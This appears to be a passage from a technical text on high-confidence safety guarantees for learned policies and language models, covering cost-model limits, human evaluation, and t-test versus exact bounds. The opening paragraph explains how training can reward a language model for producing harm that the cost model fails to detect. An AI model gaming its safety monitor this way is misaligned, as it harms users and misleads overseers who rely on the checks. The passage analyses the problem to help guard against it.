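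Suppose the cost model assigns a cost of 1 to responses it classifies as harmful and 0 to all others, but detects only half of all harmful responses. A language model that meets a limit of 1% could then give harmful responses 2% of the time. Training can widen this gap because it rewards the language model for lowering its cost, whether by avoiding harm or by producing harm that the cost model misses.

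The developer can fix this by having people judge the candidate's responses in the final test. The guarantee then depends on human judgements instead of the cost model's scores. For a limit of 1% at δ = 0.05, the minimum is again 299 prompts if nobody finds a harmful response, which is a manageable number for people to judge.

Proponents of the approach can reply that they never claimed it would supply the right measure. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* states that the framework does not give machines morality or human-like values, but is meant to make it easier for users to define and limit behaviour they already consider undesirable. This reply is fair when the user wrote the measure and overlooked something. It is less convincing when the measure is a learned cost model, because the user did consider the harm and the model failed to detect it.

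### When the t-test or bootstrap is the main problem

Thomas and colleagues defend approximate bounds partly by arguing that the bounds' false assumption may matter less than a changing environment. Whether this is true depends largely on the amount of data. The following table shows how often a bad policy passes a t-test with δ = 0.05 in three of the examples. The first is the earlier surviving-patients example with J_min just above 0.99, so the only false assumption is that the average return has a normal distribution. The second is the policy whose return falls from 0.68 to 0.64, and the third is the two-visit example with the wrong log and J_min = 0.6.

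| Test trajectories | Average return not normal | Environment changes | Wrong action probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 25% | 36% |
| 400 | 9% | 64% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 100% | 100% |

More data improves the normal approximation but worsens the other two errors. An exact bound is therefore most useful when there is little data, disasters are rare, a few trajectories have most of the weight, or δ is very small. With many short trajectories and moderate weights, the t-test or bootstrap adds little error, and a user would gain more from checking the log and looking for trends over time.

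A cautious bound can hide the effect of a changing environment when there are few trajectories. In the second example, the clipped bound would let the bad policy pass only about 0.2% of the time with 400 trajectories, because its margin is wider than the t-test's. With 10,000 trajectories, the margin is much narrower than the change in the expected return, and the policy would pass almost every time.
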